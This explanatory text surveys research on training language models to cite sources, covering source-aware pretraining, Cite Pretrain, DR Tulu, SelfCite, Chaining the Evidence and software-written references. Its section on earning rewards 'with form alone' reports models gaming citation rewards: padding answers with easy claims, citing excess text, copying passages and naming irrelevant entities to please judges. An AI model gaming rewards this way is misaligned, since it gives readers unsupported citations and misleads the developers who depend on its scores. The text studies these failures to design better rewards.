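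Keeping track of what is true may help a model predict ordinary text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled every event, and found that 2.09% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The real figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, so detecting one false event can help a model predict the rest of the article slightly better. However, these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "the merger did not go ahead" counts as false even if the article is accurate. The clustering may reflect articles about cancelled plans more than articles with factual errors.

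## Training models to cite what they used

Most pretraining text doesn't identify its source, so one way to give citations their function is to add source labels. Another is to let the model retrieve documents and reward it for citing them properly. The best test of either approach is to remove or alter a source and see whether the citation disappears or changes. Researchers have rarely run that test on models trained in these ways, so we mostly have to infer the result from what the training rewards.

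### Adding identifiers to the training text

Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, was an early attempt to train a model to cite sources. Its developers put special tokens around the references in scientific articles, and the model learned to predict each reference from the text before it. Shaier and colleagues report that its apparent citations often matched no document, or matched one that didn't support the statement. The tokens marked where each reference began and ended but left the rest of the article unlabelled.

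In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as where they studied or worked, and had its own identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". No fact appeared in more than one document, so every question had exactly one correct source.

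The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of them and give the source document's identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, which had been in its pretraining data but which it had not been trained to cite.

The model seldom cited the right source when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. However, the repetition increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another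 method avoided the repetition by putting the identifier at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier.

Training also had to include each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

When a question names Lora Johnston, the model can infer that the identifier contains "joh", which makes the task easier. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on this clue. The software allowed only identifiers that appeared in the training text, so the model could not invent one.

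### From invented biographies to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on Wikipedia, scientific papers from arXiv, web pages from Common Crawl, and a set of fictional documents that the model could not have seen. They identified each document by its title. In the simpler of their two methods, which they call passive indexing, they put the title at the end of each section of text.

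Their other method, active indexing, adds synthetic exercises that link documents and their contents in both directions. Some name a document and ask what it contains. Others combine passages from several documents, and the model learns to write an answer with the right title after each statement. After this continued pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions with citations.

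The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B. For Wikipedia and web pages, this is the percentage of citations that support their statements. For the other two sets, it is the percentage that match the one document the question is based on, which may count some suitable citations as wrong.

| Source of the questions | Fine-tuning only | Titles at the end | Titles and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
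| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The first column of results is a rough version of the removal test, because that model had no continued pretraining on the documents. It correctly cites almost none of the fictional ones, so the 24.4% in the last column must come from the added training. The same reasoning doesn't work for Wikipedia, because the model had already read it in its original pretraining and can often guess an article's title from the question, since the title is usually the name of the subject. Neither study ran the more exact test of leaving out one document, training again and checking whether the model stopped citing it.

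Guessing doesn't explain the results on the fictional documents. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to each question and its answer. The correct title came 208th on average. In a version of the experiment with only these documents, precision was 55.9% when the correct title was among the most similar and still 40.0% when it was among the least similar.

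Citations improved with model size and with the number of exercises. A model with 3 billion weights instead of 7 billion had a precision of 10.5% on the fictional documents. In the main experiment, the exercises contained about seven times as much text as the documents. In a separate test, precision was still rising when they contained 16 times as much.

Repeating the documents more times helped the model name a document when given its full text, raising accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the exercises, accuracy was 95.2% given the full text and 54.2% given only the question and answer.

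Source labels alone therefore teach a model to associate a document with its name, but not to recall the name when given a fact. Huang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which source hints at the start of pretraining documents changed a model's behaviour without teaching it to cite. This fits what Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with their reliability tags. To cite from memory, a model seems to need practice recalling the source of a fact.

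Even with that practice, a correct title may not be where the model learned the fact. Both studies introduced their labels after the models had finished ordinary pretraining. This doesn't matter for invented people or fictional documents, but a model may have already learned a fact about a real city from a hundred other pages. The method is also expensive, and in every row of the table, more than two thirds of its citations were wrong. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the labels to sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

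Huang and colleagues found that retrieval did better than citing from memory when the search engine returned good results, and worse when it returned poor ones. Combining the two generally worked best, so identifiers in the training text may be most useful as a backup.

### Rewarding citations to retrieved passages

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early models trained to support their answers with passages from the web. Both relied on human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect. Many newer methods use another language model as the judge.

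One of these methods produced DR Tulu-8B, an open model that searches for information and writes long reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5 with search tools. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that called for long answers.

The model can search the web, open a page or search for paragraphs in scientific papers, up to ten times per question. Each passage it receives has an identifier. In its answer, the model wraps each claim that needs support in a tag containing the identifier of the supporting passage.

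To calculate the citation reward, software splits the answer into claims. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each cited claim two ratings. The support rating *r* is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The relevance rating *p* is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. For an uncited claim, *p* is 1, and *r* is 1 if the claim needs no citation and 0 if it does. The score for a claim is

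score = 2*rp* ÷ (*r* + *p*)

or 0 if both ratings are 0. The reward for the whole answer is

reward = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*

where *F* is the average score of the claims and *V* is the share of cited identifiers that belong to passages the model really received.

Here is an invented answer with four claims.

| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1843. | A passage that gives this date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
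| It cost £12,000 and took three years to build. | A passage that gives only the cost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| It carries 9,000 cars a day. | A passage about farming | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridges help people cross rivers. | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average score is 0.67. All the cited passages exist, so *V* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8.

The main reward, though, came from a list of criteria for each question, such as mentioning a particular finding. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria after a web search and added new ones during training by comparing several of the model's answers.

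Over the full course of reinforcement learning, citation precision on a set of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3% to 90.5%. Recall, which measures how well the citations support the answer's claims, rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's deep-research system scored 77.4% on precision and 43.1% on recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers in this evaluation, so the improvement doesn't come only from learning to score well with GPT-4.1-mini.

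It is less clear how much of the gain came from the citation reward. The researchers turned it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps, because it was slow and no longer seemed to help, and turned it back on at step 3,350 because citations had become worse. They also continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 both with and without it. On the scientific questions, where citation quality makes up half of the score, the model scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. Both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that the reward didn't have to be on continuously. The later decline suggests that citation quality can fade without it.

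If a passage is removed, its identifier becomes invalid, and the reward falls if the model still cites it. If the passage is altered to contradict the claim, a good judge would lower the rating. The reward therefore favours correct citations, but it doesn't test whether they are faithful. A model that remembered a date and then found a passage to match would get the same reward as one that took the date from the passage. Shao and colleagues did not remove or alter passages to see how often this happened.

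### SelfCite: scoring a citation by removing its source

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the removal test into the reward. The model receives a long text with numbered sentences and, after each statement in its answer, gives the numbers of the sentences that support it. During training, the researchers score these citations by altering the text and measuring how the probability the model gives its own statement changes, rather than by having a judge rate them.

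They make two comparisons. If the cited sentences are necessary, removing them should make the statement less likely. If they are sufficient, keeping only them should leave the statement about as likely as before. The logarithms of these changes are

drop = ln *p*(statement | full text) − ln *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences)

hold = ln *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − ln *p*(statement | full text)

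When the two are added together, the terms for the full text cancel:

reward = ln *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − ln *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences)

Suppose a text about a bridge has three sentences. Sentence 1 gives the year the bridge opened, sentence 2 describes a flood, and sentence 3 gives the bridge's nickname. The model writes "The bridge opened in 1843." With the full text, it gives this statement a probability of 0.80. With only sentence 1, the probability is 0.72, and without sentence 1, it is 0.02.

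| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | ln 36 = 3.58 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | ln 0.025 = −3.69 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.02 | ln 40 = 3.69 |

For sentence 1, the drop is ln(0.80/0.02) = 3.69 and the hold is ln(0.72/0.80) = −0.11, for a total of 3.58. Citing the flood instead lowers the total by more than seven points. But citing the whole text gets the highest reward, because it keeps everything that could make the statement more likely.

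If the model already knows when the bridge opened, the probability without sentence 1 might be 0.70, and the reward for citing it would be only ln(0.72/0.70) = 0.03. The reward would be low because the model hardly needed the sentence. The citation would still be correct, and DR Tulu would give it full reward.

SelfCite has the opposite weakness, because it can reward citing a sentence that contradicts the model's statement. Suppose the text says that errors fell by 12% and the model misreads this as a rise. The model's statement may still depend heavily on that sentence, in which case citing it would earn a high reward. A reward for faithful citation therefore needs to check both whether the model used the source and whether the source supports the claim.

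Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 document-question pairs.

They evaluated the citations by F1, which combines precision and recall as DR Tulu's score combines *p* and *r*. Choosing the best of ten citations raised average F1 over five datasets from 73.8 to 77.5. The trained model reached 77.9 without the extra sampling and 79.1 with it. Its answers were about as accurate as before training.

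GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so these results show that the citations became more correct. The researchers did not test whether the trained model changed or dropped its citations when the source was removed. SelfCite still comes closest of these methods to training for function, because its reward depends on what happens without the source.

### How a model can earn a reward with form alone

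Developers cannot reward function directly, so they reward something they can measure, and a model may find an easier way to score well. Some of DR Tulu's rewards are explicitly for form. One gives full marks for making three searches, regardless of the results, and another gives credit for including at least one citation tag. These rewards helped the model learn the format, and the format reward reached its maximum early in training.

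The main citation reward also gives credit for form. An answer that cited only real passages would still get 0.4 for valid identifiers even if none of them supported its claims. Easy claims raise the reward too. If the invented answer about the bridge had four more sentences as obvious as "Bridges help people cross rivers", its average score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 and its reward from 0.8 to 0.9, although the claim about traffic would be just as badly supported. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the model added such claims, and their main reward for covering important points encourages answers that go beyond the obvious.

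In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by deciding in advance which claims need evidence. Their search agents answer questions that link several facts, such as which film was based on a novel by a nurse born in a certain port. Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements with the names left blank. The agent has to fill in every name and cite web pages that support every statement.

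The agent tries each question several times. If an attempt gives the wrong answer, its reward is 0. Otherwise it is

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements supported ÷ highest share in any attempt)

If the best attempt supports eight of ten statements, a correct attempt that supports six receives a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 6/8 = 0.925. The agent can't raise its reward by adding easy claims, because they aren't on the list of statements.

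The agents found another shortcut: they could satisfy a statement by naming someone or something that fitted it but had nothing to do with the final answer. In the film example, an agent could name any nurse who had written a novel. The researchers therefore counted a statement only if other supported statements connected it to the answer. Without this check, a model with 4 billion weights did worse on all four sets of test questions, and its accuracy on one set fell from 50.2% to 44.0%.

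Training only for correct answers also reduced citations. On questions that all the agents could finish, a model with 30 billion weights cited an average of 3.8 web pages before reinforcement learning and supported 6.2 of about ten statements. After training with a reward for correct answers alone, these figures fell to 3.5 and 5.3. With the citation reward, they rose to 4.3 and 6.6. Rewarding only correct answers gives an agent little incentive to verify them by looking for more evidence.

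However, the reward does more to tie the whole answer to evidence than to tie each citation to its own source, because the judge compares the statements with the combined text of all the cited pages. An agent could put the wrong link after a claim without being penalized, as long as it cited the right page somewhere else.

Citing too much is the obvious way to exploit a method like this, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 links per answer. This happened in SelfCite, where the citations with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them learned to cite more text. The table shows precision on the HotpotQA questions and average citation length over all five datasets.

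| Model | Precision | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.9% | 83.5 |
| Trained without a correction for length | 62.9% | 152.9 |
| Trained with a correction for length | 82.3% | 105.7 |

To stop length from being a clue to which citation was better, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter of the two citations in each training pair. The model then had to learn which sentences to cite. This didn't fully solve the problem. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, the average citation length rose to 195.2 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 64.4, almost back to where it had started.

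A model can also satisfy a judge by copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives average claim scores a weight of 0.6 and valid citations a weight of 0.4, as DR Tulu does. Its instructions to the judge describe the highest rating partly as "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical". A model that copies a sentence from a passage and cites the passage is almost certain to get full marks. The citation has its function, since the wording would change if the passage did, but the reader gets a collection of extracts that may not answer the question.

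DR Tulu's changing criteria are partly meant to prevent this. When GPT-4.1 compares the model's answers, it can add criteria that lower the reward for bad habits, such as copying. Shao and colleagues don't measure how well this works for copying, but they do show it reducing another habit. When they trained a model on a single request for a survey article, some of its answers unexpectedly contained computer code. Code was less common with changing criteria than with one fixed criterion.

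A model can also learn what a particular judge rewards. DR Tulu's developers compared their usual training with a version that skipped the fine-tuning on examples. That version got higher rewards during training but did much worse in the final tests. It may have learned habits that earned high scores from GPT-4.1-mini but not from the other judges, though the tests also used different criteria, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of better citations unless a different judge, preferably a person, confirms the improvement.

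Zhang and colleagues had people check their judge's decisions on 164 statements and found that 95.1% were right. The statements came from only ten answers, all written before reinforcement learning began. A judge's accuracy may fall as the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so developers would need to repeat the check on answers from the trained model.

### Letting software write the reference

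Developers can also prevent some errors without training the model. Szeider built MCP-DBLP, a system in which the language model never writes the details of a reference. A user gives the model a rough description, such as "Devlin paper from 2018". The model searches DBLP, a catalogue of more than 6 million computer science publications, and chooses a record. It passes the record's key to a program, which downloads the entry and writes it straight into the bibliography file. The model passes the key as soon as it finds the paper, because it might copy the key wrongly if it waited.

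Szeider tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions of papers. The table compares the system with ordinary web search and with a version in which the model searched DBLP but wrote the entries itself. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
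| Right paper, details missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| No paper found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Searching the catalogue eliminated wrong details, and letting software write the entry also eliminated missing ones. Neither change did much to stop the model from citing the wrong paper, which Szeider attributes to descriptions that fitted several papers. In normal use, the model could ask the user which paper they meant. The comparison with web search is somewhat unfair, because the correct answers also came from DBLP.

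Like the World Bank's system for verified numbers, this design guarantees that what the reader sees matches a record. The reference will point to a catalogued work and give the catalogue's details, but that work may not support the sentence citing it. The test didn't measure this, because the model received descriptions of papers rather than claims that needed support.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to choose which work to cite. Given a passage from a published paper, the model must find the work that the author cited there. It can take five actions to search for and inspect papers, and it must choose a paper that it retrieved and that has a record in the catalogue Semantic Scholar. The search results exclude the paper that the passage came from, so the model can't find the answer in that paper's bibliography. The reward depends on whether the model finds the work that the author cited.

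This method makes invented references impossible, but it treats the author's choice of paper as the right one. A model trained this way may learn to favour famous papers, as human authors do, and it gets no reward for finding a different paper that supports the claim better. Rewarding it for citing papers that support the claim would require a judge to compare the claim with the paper's text, and the model might again learn to please the judge.

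In the removal test, if someone deletes a record from DBLP, the software that writes the references can't insert that reference. But if a correction reverses a paper's main finding, the paper's title, authors and year may stay the same, and the software would still insert the same reference after a claim that the paper no longer supports.
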